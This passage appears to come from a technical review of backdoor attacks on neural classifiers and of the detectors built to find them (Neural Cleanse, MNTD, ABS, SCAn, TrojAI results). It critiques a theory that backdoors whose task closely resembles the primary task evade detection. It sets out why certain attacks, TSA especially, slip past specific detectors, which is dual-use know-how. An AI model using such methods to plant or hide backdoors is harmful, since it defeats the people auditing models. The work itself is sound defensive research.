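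There is little evidence on how the difference in outputs affects whether the attack succeeds. WB and TSA both reduced this difference, but WB became hard to learn while TSA remained easy. Theories of trigger strength do not resolve the question, because they assume that the attacker wants the target label with certainty, or trains on it as if it were certain. They do not cover an attacker who accepts a probability of 0.55.

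The backdoor task conflicts with the ordinary task when triggered inputs are also common in nature, because a model can return only one label for a given input. Wang, Xian and colleagues prove lower bounds on error that reflect this conflict, since overlap between triggered and ordinary inputs raises the error on both.

TSA appears to avoid the conflict, since it has the lowest $\kappa$ and the highest success rate at small $\beta$. But its $\kappa$ of 22 would mean that about 230 of the 5,000 automobile images in the training set already look like triggered images and are correctly labeled. They would outnumber the attacker's 25 images nine to one, and a model that learned the true label probabilities would classify almost all such images as automobiles. The actual model classified 79% of them as airplanes. The most likely explanation is that triggered images are much rarer than the estimate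 of $\kappa$ implies, which is plausible given how rough that estimate is. TSA is therefore good evidence that a backdoor can work when the model's outputs are close to a benign model's, but not that a network can learn a backdoor from a few examples when triggered inputs are common in natural data.

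## How backdoor detectors work and why a similar task should evade them

Someone checking a suspect model for a backdoor does not know the trigger or the target label, and usually has no benign copy for comparison. Detectors therefore look for traces that backdoors tend to leave. Tang and colleagues group detectors by whether they examine the model's outputs, its weights, or the inputs to which it gives the same label. They argue that a backdoor becomes harder to find in all three places as its task becomes more similar to the primary task.

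### Detectors that examine outputs

Trigger inversion relies on the fact that a backdoor makes one label unusually easy to reach. To make a benign model classify every photograph as an airplane, one normally has to change a large part of each photograph. In a model with a patch backdoor, a small patch is enough. The defender therefore searches for the smallest pattern that sends many clean inputs to one label. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping*, give a general form of this search. With a penalty on the size of the pattern, it reads

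$$\min_{M, D} \; \sum_{x \in X} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta\big((1 - M) \odot x + M \odot D\big),\, t\right) + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1$$

$X$ is a small set of clean inputs, $t$ is the label under suspicion, and $D$ and $M$ are the pattern and mask from the patch formula. The weights $\Theta$ stay fixed. The loss is small when the model gives the label $t$ to inputs with the pattern. The last term adds up the values in the mask, so it grows with the size of the pattern, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts relative to the loss. Training algorithms calculate how the loss changes with each weight. The search uses the same method to calculate how the loss changes with each pixel, so it can improve the pattern step by step.

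Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, runs this search once for every label and compares the sizes of the resulting patterns. Suppose nine labels of a ten-label model need patterns of 60 to 90 pixels and "airplane" needs only 6. Neural Cleanse would treat that as an outlier and report a backdoor with the target "airplane". Models with more labels take longer to check. According to Yu and colleagues, a model with 250 labels takes more than eight days.

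K-ARM builds on Neural Cleanse and was one of the winning entries in TrojAI, a US research programme. It uses reinforcement learning to search efficiently through candidate triggers of different sizes and shapes. However, it assumes that the trigger is smaller than a set maximum size, so it can miss a faint pattern that covers the whole image.

Gradient search can fail even when a small trigger exists, because it may step over a narrow solution or settle on a worse one. Zhu and colleagues wanted to know why it succeeds so often. For ten attacks on CIFAR-10, they measured how much they could alter a trigger before the backdoor stopped working. In general, the more alteration a backdoor tolerated, the better Neural Cleanse detected it. Backdoors often tolerated more noise in the trigger than the model tolerated in the features it used for its ordinary task. The search could therefore succeed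 by finding something close to the trigger.

Searching for a trigger in text takes an extra step because a word cannot be changed slightly. PICCOLO, one of the TrojAI detectors, replaces a word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities instead. The search produces a list of likely trigger words rather than an exact trigger. PICCOLO then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. On 3,839 text models, it reached an AUC of about 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

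MNTD examines a model's outputs without reconstructing a trigger. The defender trains a second classifier on the outputs of many models known to be benign or backdoored, and searches for a set of inputs on which the two groups' outputs differ most. To test a suspect model, the defender runs it on these inputs, and the second classifier predicts from the outputs whether the model is backdoored. The inputs need not resemble the trigger, so MNTD can detect a backdoor that also changes how the model behaves on inputs without the trigger.

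### Detectors that examine neurons and weights

ABS looks for individual neurons that control the prediction. It raises the activity of one neuron at a time and records which neurons cause an abnormally large change in the predicted label. For each of these, it searches for an input pattern that activates the neuron and gives many different inputs the same label. If it finds one, it reports a backdoor. A backdoor spread over many neurons is harder for ABS to find, because raising the activity of any one of them may not change the label.

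TND compares two kinds of small change to an image. One is a single pattern that changes the predictions for many images, whatever the new labels are. The other is computed separately for each image and pushes the prediction towards a chosen label. The two have little in common in a benign model but resemble each other in a backdoored one, presumably because both use the shortcut to the target label. Tang and colleagues classify ABS and TND as weight detectors, although both also run inputs through the model.

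Other detectors need no inputs. One TrojAI team calculated simple statistics for each layer's weights, such as the largest value, the average and the spread, along with the layer's singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. A standard classifier then learned from labelled models which combinations of these values indicate a backdoor. Comparing weights one by one would not work well, because reordering a layer's neurons, together with their connections, doesn't change any output. Averages and singular values stay the same when neurons are reordered.

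DFBScanner, the detector from 2026 that reads only the last layer's weights, uses a more specific clue. The last layer computes a score for each label $i$ from the hidden features $h$:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

A trigger that shifts the features by $\delta$ has to raise the target class's score above all others. Training can achieve this by increasing the target's weights $w_t$ in the direction of $\delta$ or its constant $b_t$. Yu and colleagues found that the effect varied with the attack and the network design, so a single statistic was unreliable. They defined 62 statistics and selected useful combinations using 160 benign and 864 backdoored models. The detector compares a suspect model's scores with the average scores of benign models.

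Its detection rate of 97.17% and false alarm rate of 0.95% come from a test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 benign models, so there were only two false alarms. In a larger test on 4,320 backdoored and 382 benign models, the detection rate was 97.22% and the false alarm rate 4.19%. A scan took about a millisecond. To set the detector up, the defender needs suitable labelled models, ideally with the same network design and dataset as the suspect model.

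HTell, another detector from 2026 by some of the same researchers, feeds random numbers into the last block of the network in place of hidden features. A benign model should spread its predictions fairly evenly over the labels. In a backdoored model, the target label often takes up an enlarged region of the feature space, so the model predicts it more often than the others. Yu and colleagues report that HTell detected 99.03% of more than 6,000 backdoored models and falsely flagged 2.11% of more than 700 benign ones, taking 12.69 milliseconds per model. It requires no information about what the trigger looks like or which inputs carry it.

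### Detectors that examine inputs and hidden features

Some defenders also have data that includes triggered inputs, such as the training set. Suppose a backdoored model classifies 5,000 ordinary airplane images and 500 triggered automobile images as "airplane". The model may rely on different hidden features for the triggered automobiles than for the ordinary airplanes.

Activation clustering (AC) checks each class for triggered inputs. It reduces the hidden features of each input with that label to ten numbers and divides the inputs into two groups. It then calculates how much closer each input lies to its own group than to the other. A clear separation suggests that one of the groups contains triggered inputs.

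SCAn makes a similar check with a statistical model. It first estimates from clean data how hidden features normally vary. For each class, it then tests whether two distributions fit the features much better than one. If a class has an abnormally high score, SCAn reports a backdoor targeting that class. Both methods can fail if the attacker makes the hidden features of triggered inputs resemble those of ordinary inputs.

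*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clusters inputs by how much each of their properties contributes to the network's output, which is easier to interpret. The paper studies a small network that classifies records of computer traffic as harmless or malicious, using 121 properties of each record. For any one record, such a network's output before the final step is a weighted sum of these properties. The method calculates each property's contribution to the sum, groups records with similar contributions and compares each group with the largest one.

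If the trigger is a particular value in one field, that field contributes unusually strongly to the model's predictions for the triggered records. In experiments, having the trigger in 1% of the records was enough to produce this effect. A person still has to inspect the field and decide whether somebody planted the pattern or the model learned an odd but harmless rule.

A defender can also check inputs one at a time while the model is in use. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, which replaces one region of an image at a time with plausible content, checks whether the predicted label changes, and then cleans the suspicious regions. TRIM lowered the attack success rate to as low as 1.16%, but it protects individual predictions and does not determine whether the model has a backdoor.

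### What worked in TrojAI

TrojAI tested weight analysis and trigger inversion on models the competing teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a set of reference models, but becomes much less effective on large, complex networks. Trigger inversion takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. By the time Zhu and colleagues wrote their paper, inversion had won nine of eleven rounds and weight analysis the other two.

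For five later rounds, the final report gives an AUC both for one team's weight statistics and for a method it lists under trigger inversion.

| Round | Weight statistics | Method listed under trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.71 |

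The two approaches differed greatly only in object detection, where a model finds and labels several things in one picture. They did about equally well in the other rounds, and the last malware round was difficult for both.

The report attributes the effect of model size to spare capacity. A small network that needs all its weights for a difficult task has little room for a backdoor, so the attacker has to make changes that stand out. In a large network with a simple task, many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor. In a test with one dataset and one type of trigger, detection became less accurate as the models grew. Larger models also produce more statistics, so the detector needs more labelled models to learn from, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. DFBScanner's good results on a vision transformer fit this second explanation, since its developers had labelled models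 of the same design.

Inversion also has limits. Reese and colleagues note that it assumes a small, consistent trigger and may fail when several triggers lead to the same label. In one object-detection round, existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse would have needed an average of 50 hours per model. The time limit was ten minutes, so one team had to develop a faster search that discards unpromising candidates early.

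### The argument from distance to detectability

Each of these detectors looks for a particular trace, and an attacker who knows the detector can try to avoid leaving it. Tang and colleagues wanted a measure that would also apply to detectors nobody has invented yet. Their argument has three steps:

1. To detect a backdoor, one has to distinguish a model that performs the backdoor task from one that performs the primary task.
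2. Two distributions are harder to distinguish when the distance between them is smaller.
3. A small task distance therefore limits every detector.

The second step has an exact form if the evidence consists of one labelled input. After the coin toss described earlier, the best guess is the task under which the drawn input and label are more probable. This guess is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{x, y} \max\left(\Pr\nolimits_P(x, y),\, \Pr\nolimits_b(x, y)\right) = \frac{1 + d}{2}$$

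where $d$ is the task distance. The equation holds because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them. Over all pairs, the averages add up to 1 and the half-differences add up to $d$.

This limit is far too strict when applied to real attacks. If automobiles are a tenth of all images, $\beta = 0.1$ and the normalised distance is 0.98, the patch attack on CIFAR-10 has a task distance of about 0.0098, and the best guess from one draw would be right 50.5% of the time. For TSA, with a normalised distance of 0.37, the figure is 50.2%. If the formula limited real detectors, both backdoors would be practically undetectable, but several detectors easily find patch backdoors.

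### What one random draw leaves out

A defender can collect more than one input. Take the earlier road-sign example with $\kappa = 1{,}000$, where triggered stop signs make up 0.01% of inputs in the primary task and 0.99% in the backdoor task. A sample of 1,000 inputs would contain, on average, 0.1 triggered signs if drawn from the primary task and 9.9 if drawn from the backdoor task. A defender who recognised the trigger and guessed "backdoor task" only when the sample contained at least three triggered signs would be right about 99.8% of the time. AC and SCAn similarly benefit from large samples, although they have to find the triggered inputs without knowing the trigger.

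More importantly, a defender who has the model doesn't have to draw inputs at random. Suppose two models give identical outputs except on one image that makes up a billionth of all inputs in both tasks. The task distance is then at most a billionth, and random draws would almost never reveal a difference, but anyone who tried that image would see it. Trigger inversion looks for such rare inputs, using the gradient to guide its search. How well a backdoor evades this search depends on how hard those inputs are to find. For some specially constructed backdoors, cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient search can succeed.

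Conversely, a large task distance may not help a detector. Much of the distance can come from how often a model's designers expected each input to occur, but its output includes only label probabilities. In the road-sign example, raising $\kappa$ from 10 to 1,000 increased the normalised distance from 0.15 to 0.98, but the two models' probabilities for "speed limit" on triggered signs stayed at 0.40 and 0.55. The increase would not have helped a detector that examined only those outputs.

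Experiments by Zhu and colleagues, again including Tang, point to another gap. They found that an attacker can use poisoned data to make a backdoor respond only to a nearly exact copy of the trigger, which defeated the inversion detectors they tested. The backdoored model still gives the target label when the real trigger is present, so its outputs on triggered inputs need not be any closer to a benign model's. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure task distance, but it seems a backdoor can become much harder to find even when the tasks are no more similar.

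### The lemma on outputs

Besides the general argument, Tang and colleagues present three lemmas, one for each group of detectors. All three assume that the attacker has fixed the trigger function and set $\beta = 1/\kappa$, which makes triggered inputs as common in the backdoor task as in nature. Every attack in the detection experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, which is larger than its $1/\kappa$, so none meets the assumption about $\beta$ exactly.

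The lemma on outputs concerns the probability that a model gives the target label on triggered inputs. If $g_b$ and $g_P$ are the output probabilities of the backdoored and the benign model, then

$$\mathbb{E}_b\left[g_b(A(x))_t\right] - \mathbb{E}_P\left[g_P(A(x))_t\right] \leq \alpha \kappa$$

The averages are over the triggered inputs in each task. At $\beta = 1/\kappa$, the right-hand side equals the normalised distance $\alpha/\beta$, which here is the difference in labels, $S$. In the road-sign example with $\kappa = 10$, the probability rises by 0.15, from 0.40 to 0.55, which is exactly the limit $\alpha\kappa$.

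This is the kind of result the argument needs. It sets an upper limit, so a small normalised distance guarantees that the outputs are close on average. It can also be extended to the attacks that Tang and colleagues tested. For any $\beta$ between $1/\kappa$ and 1, the correct lower limit on the task distance implies

$$S \leq \frac{Z \alpha}{\beta}$$

and the difference in the target label's average probability can't exceed $S$. $Z$ is close to 1 for these attacks. If the reported distances are right, the TSA model's average probability for "airplane" on triggered automobiles is at most about 0.37 above a benign model's. For the patch attack, the limit is about 0.99 and therefore excludes almost nothing.

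Whether a detector can notice a small difference also depends on how much benign models differ from one another. Training starts from random weights, so two benign models rarely give the same probabilities. If their average output on triggered signs typically varies by 0.15, a backdoored model whose average is 0.15 higher looks normal, but it would stand out if theirs varied by only 0.01. Tang and colleagues mention this randomness to support their conclusion, but the lemma contains no measure of it.

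A small difference in probability can also change the label. By definition, the backdoored model gives every triggered input in the backdoor region a different label from the benign model, even if the two models' probabilities are 0.55 and 0.40. Inversion may still fail, because these inputs are close to the benign model's decision boundary. A slightly different pattern of similar size would probably change the benign model's prediction too, so a small reconstructed trigger would no longer be good evidence of a backdoor.

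### The lemma on weights

For weight detectors, Tang and colleagues assume that the defender measures the distance between the suspect model's weights, $\omega_b$, and those of the most similar benign model available, $\omega_P$. The lemma is

$$\frac{\kappa \sqrt{mL}}{\lVert \phi(X) \rVert_2}\, \alpha \;\leq\; \lVert \omega_b - \omega_P \rVert_2$$

$X$ is a set of $m$ inputs, $L$ is the number of labels, and $\phi(X)$ describes how the outputs on these inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The derivation treats the backdoored model as a benign model after further training, and assumes that its outputs change in proportion to changes in its weights.

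This inequality gives only a lower limit on how much the weights differ. If the task distance is large, the weights must differ by at least a certain amount, but if it is close to zero, the limit is also close to zero and any two models satisfy it. Tang and colleagues therefore correctly conclude that an attacker who wants similar weights needs a small task distance, but a small task distance does not guarantee similar weights.

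Reordering the neurons of a benign model leaves its outputs unchanged, so the task distance is zero, but the distance between the weights can be large. A backdoor might also change the weights very little overall and still leave a recognisable trace, for example in the constant $b_t$ of one label. DFBScanner looks for such traces. ABS and TND, the two detectors that represent this group in the experiments, don't measure the distance between weights.

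The printed limit is also too high when there are more than two labels. Its proof divides the sum of the output differences by the number of labels, but the definition of $\alpha$ does not. Correcting this lowers the limit by a factor of $L/2$, which is five for CIFAR-10. The corrected limit would still be only a lower limit.

### The lemma on hidden features

The last lemma uses Hotelling's test, a standard way to decide whether two groups of measurements have different averages. One group contains hidden features from the benign model and the other contains hidden features from the backdoored model. Tang and colleagues assume that both follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes their spread. Their limit on the test statistic, $T^2$, amounts to

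$$\left(\frac{1}{n_P} + \frac{1}{n_b}\right) T^2 \leq \lambda_{\max}\, \alpha^2$$

The two groups contain $n_P$ and $n_b$ inputs, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma^{-1}$. A small $\alpha$ would make the groups hard to tell apart.

The proof requires the distance between the two means to be no larger than the total variation distance, which can never exceed 1. Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 10 apart are a counterexample, because their total variation distance is only about 0.9999994. The mistake comes from the earlier claim that total variation distance is never smaller than Wasserstein distance. That claim is false even for images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and hidden features don't have to stay within that range.

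One can correct this step for normal distributions. If $D_M$ is the distance between the means, measured in standard deviations, and $d_h$ is the total variation distance between the groups, then

$$d_h = 2\,\Phi\left(\frac{D_M}{2}\right) - 1, \qquad T^2 = \frac{n_P n_b}{n_P + n_b}\, D_M^2$$

A smaller $d_h$ makes the test statistic $T^2$ smaller, but $T^2$ also grows with the amount of data. For $d_h = 0.37$, the means are about 0.96 standard deviations apart, and with 1,000 inputs in each group, $T^2$ is about 464. For a single feature, a value above 4 would be unusual if the means were equal, so a detector with this much data would easily detect the difference.

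The lemma still fails after the correction, because $d_h$ is not the task distance. The proof relies on the rule that processing two sets of inputs with the same function can't increase the total variation distance between them, but here the features come from two different networks. Two benign models can perform the same task and still have completely different hidden features, which would give a task distance of zero and a $d_h$ of 1.

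AC and SCAn instead compare genuine members of the target class with triggered inputs that received the same label, within a single model. Genuine airplanes and automobiles with a trigger are different images, however similar the two tasks are. If the model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.99 for genuine airplanes and 0.55 for triggered automobiles, the last layer must have received different features for them. A small difference from the benign model's outputs might therefore help to separate the two groups, although AC and SCAn may not detect this difference in features.

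### Examining inputs and outputs together

Only one of the three lemmas, the one on outputs, supports the conclusion that a similar task hides a backdoor. It gives good reason to expect a similar task to hinder detectors that compare outputs on triggered inputs, as long as benign models vary enough to hide the remaining difference. For the other detectors, the link between task distance and detectability is a hypothesis that needs experiments. In their part of the final TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues, Tang's team wrote that task distance "determines" detectability, which is a stronger claim than the lemmas justify.

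The two tasks differ in how often triggered inputs occur and in which labels those inputs receive, but current detectors mostly examine one of these differences at a time. Tang and colleagues also use the theory to suggest that a detector that considered both might find backdoors that look normal in either respect alone, though they did not build one.

The road-sign example with $\kappa = 1{,}000$ shows how this could help. The backdoored model's probability for "speed limit" is only 0.15 higher than a benign model's, which might be due to chance. Signs with the sticker are 99 times as common in the backdoor task as in nature, but that could be innocent too, for example if the photographs came from a town where somebody put stickers on the signs. It would be more suspicious if the sticker were both too common and the reason for the higher probability. The method of Høyheim and colleagues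 comes close to testing for this combination, because a property's contribution depends on both its value in the data and the model's response to it.

To apply the idea, a defender needs data that includes the attacker's triggered inputs, because the model alone does not show how common they were. The idea would also help less against an attacker who matched both the frequencies and the outputs. With $\kappa = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, signs with the sticker are exactly as common in the backdoor task as in nature, so the detector can use only the difference of 0.15 in the outputs.

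## Experiments on task distance and detection

Most of the experimental evidence on whether a similar task hides a backdoor comes from one large test by Tang and colleagues. They used the image datasets CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs), ImageNet (photographs of many kinds of object) and VGGFace2 (faces). On each of the four, they trained 200 benign models and, for each of six attacks, 200 backdoored models, making 800 benign and 4,800 backdoored models in total. The attacks were BadNets, SIG, WB, CB, IAB and their own TSA. They randomly chose one source class and one target class for each backdoor, and one of four network designs for each model. The number of triggered examples was always 10% of the size of the source class ($\beta = 0.1$). All the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time.

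The experiment then tested how accurately each of six detectors distinguished the 200 benign models from the 200 models produced by each attack, for a total of 144 tests. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The table shows the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Detector | Examines | BadNets | SIG | WB | CB | IAB | TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-ARM | Outputs | 100 | 61.75 | 79.50 | 57.25 | 80.25 | 59.25 |
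| MNTD | Outputs | 100 | 99.75 | 86.00 | 100 | 98.25 | 51.25 |
| ABS | Weights | 100 | 95.50 | 59.75 | 62.75 | 58.75 | 51.00 |
| TND | Weights | 100 | 99.75 | 67.00 | 73.75 | 53.00 | 48.75 |
| SCAn | Inputs | 100 | 100 | 70.25 | 95.25 | 74.25 | 63.25 |
| AC | Inputs | 98.00 | 99.00 | 59.75 | 90.00 | 65.75 | 55.25 |

Every detector found the patch backdoors of BadNets, and none did well against TSA. Each of the other attacks evaded only some detectors. K-ARM, which searches for small triggers, did badly against SIG and CB, whose triggers cover the whole image. Tang and colleagues suggest that WB, CB and IAB evaded ABS by spreading their effect over many neurons. SCAn and AC had trouble with WB and IAB, which mix the hidden features of triggered and ordinary inputs.

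### The correlation with task distance

To get one number per attack, Tang and colleagues took the accuracy of the best detector and rescaled it:

$$\text{detectability} = 2\,\lvert \text{accuracy} - 0.5 \rvert$$

A best accuracy of 86% gives a detectability of 0.72. They compared detectability with the normalised task distance, $\alpha/\beta$, which they estimated separately for each dataset. Each cell below gives the best accuracy in percent, the detectability and $\alpha/\beta$.

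| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100; 1.00; 0.98 | 100; 1.00; 0.96 | 97.75; 0.96; 0.92 | 98.75; 0.98; 0.95 |
| SIG | 100; 1.00; 0.99 | 100; 1.00; 1.00 | 98.75; 0.98; 0.98 | 99.00; 0.98; 0.99 |
| WB | 86.00; 0.72; 0.67 | 85.50; 0.71; 0.61 | 84.25; 0.69; 0.66 | 85.25; 0.71; 0.65 |
| CB | 100; 1.00; 1.00 | 99.50; 0.99; 1.00 | 97.25; 0.95; 0.99 | 98.25; 0.97; 1.00 |
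| IAB | 98.25; 0.97; 1.00 | 99.50; 0.99; 1.00 | 97.25; 0.95; 0.99 | 98.75; 0.98; 1.00 |
| TSA | 63.25; 0.27; 0.37 | 62.50; 0.25; 0.41 | 59.00; 0.18; 0.38 | 64.75; 0.30; 0.35 |

The published detectabilities for CB and IAB on ImageNet, 0.96 and 1.00, don't follow from the published accuracies. The table gives the corrected value of 0.95 for both, which hardly changes the overall result.

Over all 24 pairs, Tang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.9777, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising line. The two numbers differ by 0.045 on average, so the researchers describe detectability as roughly equal to $\alpha/\beta$. This approximate equality depends on the exact distances, which are unreliable. With the minimum value that their own estimate of $\kappa$ implies, TSA's distance on CIFAR-10 would be about twice its detectability.

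### Three clusters

The 24 points form three clusters. BadNets, SIG, CB and IAB account for 16 points with both values above 0.9, WB for four in the middle, and TSA for four at the bottom. The correlation is only about 0.20 within the top cluster, −0.09 within WB and −0.42 within TSA, though four points are too few for the last two to mean much. Differences within a cluster are also small enough to be mostly noise. With 400 models in a test, chance alone typically shifts TSA's detectability by about 0.05.

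The correlation therefore depends on the gaps between the clusters, and so on two attacks, TSA and WB. Leaving out TSA barely changes it, because WB then determines the slope, but leaving out both reduces it to 0.20. The four datasets add less evidence than they seem to, since each attack behaves much the same on all of them.

Reese and colleagues' results show how clusters can mislead. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect from a language model's hidden features whether an input had triggered a backdoor. Across all the backdoors, the probes' AUC correlated with the attack success rate at 0.82. But the backdoors formed two groups, depending on where the attacker's text appeared in the training examples, and the correlations within these groups were 0.48 and −0.20. The position of the text explained most of the overall correlation.

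Tang and colleagues designed TSA to have a small task distance, but that may not be the only reason it is hard to detect. TSA also keeps the backdoored model's outputs close to a benign model's on inputs without the trigger. Task distance doesn't measure this closeness, because ordinary inputs keep their usual labels in the ideal backdoor task. MNTD, however, can detect differences on any input. Its accuracy was at least 84% on the other attacks but between 51% and 55% on TSA. The measurements can't show how much of that drop comes from triggered inputs and how much from ordinary ones.

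Tang and colleagues also tested a seventh attack, IMC, which likewise computes a trigger to suit the model. MNTD detected it with 98.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They didn't report its task distance, so we can't tell whether IMC fits the pattern.

### The choice of detectors

Detectability depends on which detectors the researchers tried, and each new detector can only raise the best accuracy. MNTD mattered most in this experiment because it was the best detector, or tied for best, in 18 of the 20 comparisons that did not involve TSA.

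Without MNTD, the overall correlation would drop to about 0.83, and WB and IAB would no longer fit the pattern. On ImageNet, the best remaining detection accuracy is 75% for both attacks, although $\alpha/\beta$ is 0.66 for WB and 0.99 for IAB. On GTSRB, the order is reversed, with 82.25% for WB and 79.75% for IAB. If Tang and colleagues had run the experiment before MNTD existed, they might have concluded that IAB was hard to detect despite its large task distance.

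Using the best detector is defensible because the aim was to find out what any defender could achieve. But low detectability then means only that six particular detectors failed. Task distance can predict a single detector's accuracy poorly. For example, K-ARM's accuracies on CIFAR-10 have a correlation of just 0.28 with $\alpha/\beta$ across the six attacks.

### Which distance the experiment tested

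The table gives the normalised distance, which must be multiplied by $\beta$ and the source class's share of the images to get the task distance. For TSA on CIFAR-10, where both factors are 0.1, the task distance is $0.37 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0037$. If the researchers used the standard version of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of similar size, the task distance for BadNets there is about $0.92 \times 0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.00009$. That is about 40 times smaller than TSA's on CIFAR-10, yet the BadNets models were far easier to detect. The task distance therefore predicts detection poorly across datasets.

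The experiment never varied $\beta$, so it can't show whether dividing by $\beta$ is right. If an attacker uses a tenth as many triggered examples, $\alpha$ falls to roughly a tenth of its value, but $\alpha/\beta$ may hardly change. Detection might track $\alpha$, $\alpha/\beta$, or neither.

*CatchBackdoor* (2021), a paper on another detector, compares four detectors at "trojan rates" of 0.05 and 0.01, presumably the share of poisoned training data. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the detection score at the lower rate was within 7 percentage points of the score at the higher rate, and it rose slightly more often than it fell. In the other comparison, it rose by 24 points. Detection that stays about the same when poisoning falls to a fifth fits $\alpha/\beta$ better than $\alpha$, but it would also fit an explanation unrelated to task distance, such as the shape of the trigger.

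### Nine settings of one attack

Tang and colleagues ran a second experiment to fill the gaps between the clusters. TSA has a setting for how much the backdoored model's probability for the target label on triggered inputs should differ from the benign model's. They trained 200 backdoored models on CIFAR-10 at each of nine values of this setting, from 0.1 to 0.9, and tried to detect them with K-ARM and SCAn, the two detectors that had done best against TSA.

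Detectability rose with the normalised distance, with a correlation of 0.9795, and the two differed by 0.08 on average. At settings up to 0.5, detectability was lower than the distance, which Tang and colleagues take as a sign that better detectors are possible. At settings of 0.8 and above, it was higher, which they attribute to errors in estimating the distance. Together, these explanations could account for almost any moderate difference in either direction.

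This is better evidence than the first correlation, because the dataset and the attack stay the same and the distance takes many values. The high correlation isn't surprising, though, because any two quantities that rise steadily over nine steps will produce one. For instance, the numbers from 1 to 9 have a correlation of 0.975 with their squares.

Increasing the setting also makes the backdoored model more confident on triggered inputs and moves those inputs away from its decision boundary. Either change could make a backdoor easier to find. The experiment shows that a TSA backdoor becomes easier to detect as the backdoored model's outputs move away from a benign model's, but it provides little evidence about the other part of task distance, which is how rare triggered inputs are in nature.

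### The Trojan Detection Challenge

TSA also did well in a public competition in 2022. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a track in which entrants trained 200 backdoored models on MNIST and tried to make them hard to detect. The organisers prescribed the trigger and target label for each model and required a success rate above 97%. They scored each entry by the highest AUC among three detectors, so an ideal entry would score 0.5. According to the organisers' rules (*Tracks*), they trained one of the detectors, MNTD, on the submitted models themselves, so an entrant could not win just by using an attack that was missing from its training data.

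Di Tang won with a score of 0.493, ahead of entries that scored 0.526 and 0.542. Ordinary backdoors scored 0.941, and a method the organisers developed to evade detection scored 0.739.

Tang and colleagues cite their lead in the contest as support for TSA, but it is doubtful support for the theory of task distance. TSA normally keeps the distance small partly by choosing its own trigger, but the contest rules prescribed the triggers. The triggers in the competition's own models were random patterns, either in a small patch or blended into the whole image. If the prescribed triggers were of the same kind, digits with these triggers would almost never occur naturally, so $\alpha/\beta$ would be close to its maximum. The winning models would then have had a large normalised distance and still been undetectable by all three detectors.

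The final round showed how much detection results depend on the detectors used. The organisers used the runner-up's method to train 1,000 new MNIST models, half of them with backdoors. Entrants received no examples of these models and were supposed to reuse their earlier detectors unchanged.

| Detector | AUC in the final round |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.603 |
| MNTD | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.490 |
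| Di Tang's entry | 1.000 |
| IUB's entry | 1.000 |
| Exness's entry | 0.997 |

These backdoors were nearly undetectable to the three established detectors, but the best entries detected them perfectly. The second result fits a large task distance better than the first does, because a large distance should leave something for a good detector to find. It still doesn't really test the theory, because neither paper estimated the distance for these models and the final round didn't include Tang's own backdoors.

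### Trigger effective radius

A rival explanation concerns how precisely an input has to match the trigger. Zhu and colleagues measured this with the trigger effective radius, the smallest change to the trigger that stops the backdoor from working. For a triggered input $x'$ and a backdoored model $f_b$, it is

$$r(x') = \min_{\epsilon} \lVert \epsilon \rVert \quad \text{such that } f_b(x' + \epsilon) \neq f_b(x')$$

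where $\epsilon$ may alter only the pixels that belong to the trigger. The average over many inputs gives the radius for the whole backdoor.

In a comparison of ten attacks, with ten backdoored models for each and ten benign ones, the radius accounted for 60% of the variation in Neural Cleanse's AUC ($r^2 = 0.60$), a correlation of about 0.77. Neural Cleanse also did better at larger radii in experiments that varied the radius within a single attack.

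The equivalent share for task distance is 96%, but the comparison is unfair. Zhu and colleagues used one detector instead of the best of six, and an AUC based on ten models of each kind is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.11 if the true value is 0.75. This noise lowers the correlation however good the predictor is. The correlation for the radius also covers ten different attacks, whereas the high correlation for task distance comes largely from two.

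The two measures may apply to different detectors. The radius explains why a gradient search succeeds or fails, and Zhu and colleagues found that reducing it did not make backdoors easier to find through the network's weights. Task distance is supposed to apply to every detector, but the normalised version, $\alpha/\beta$, leaves out the tolerance that the radius measures, because it divides by the probability of the backdoor region, which is larger for a more tolerant trigger.

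The radius might also explain some of TSA's success. TSA places triggered inputs near the decision boundary, so a small change to the trigger should often change the label. Its radius is therefore probably small, at least at the low settings, which would make trigger inversion harder regardless of how similar the two tasks are. Zhu and colleagues didn't include TSA among their ten attacks.

### Backdoors that often fail

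TSA almost always worked and still had the lowest detectability, so a low success rate can't explain why it was hard to detect. But an attacker with many chances to use a backdoor may accept one that works less often, so Reese and colleagues tested whether such backdoors are harder to detect for that reason alone. They used language models left over from the TrojAI programme.

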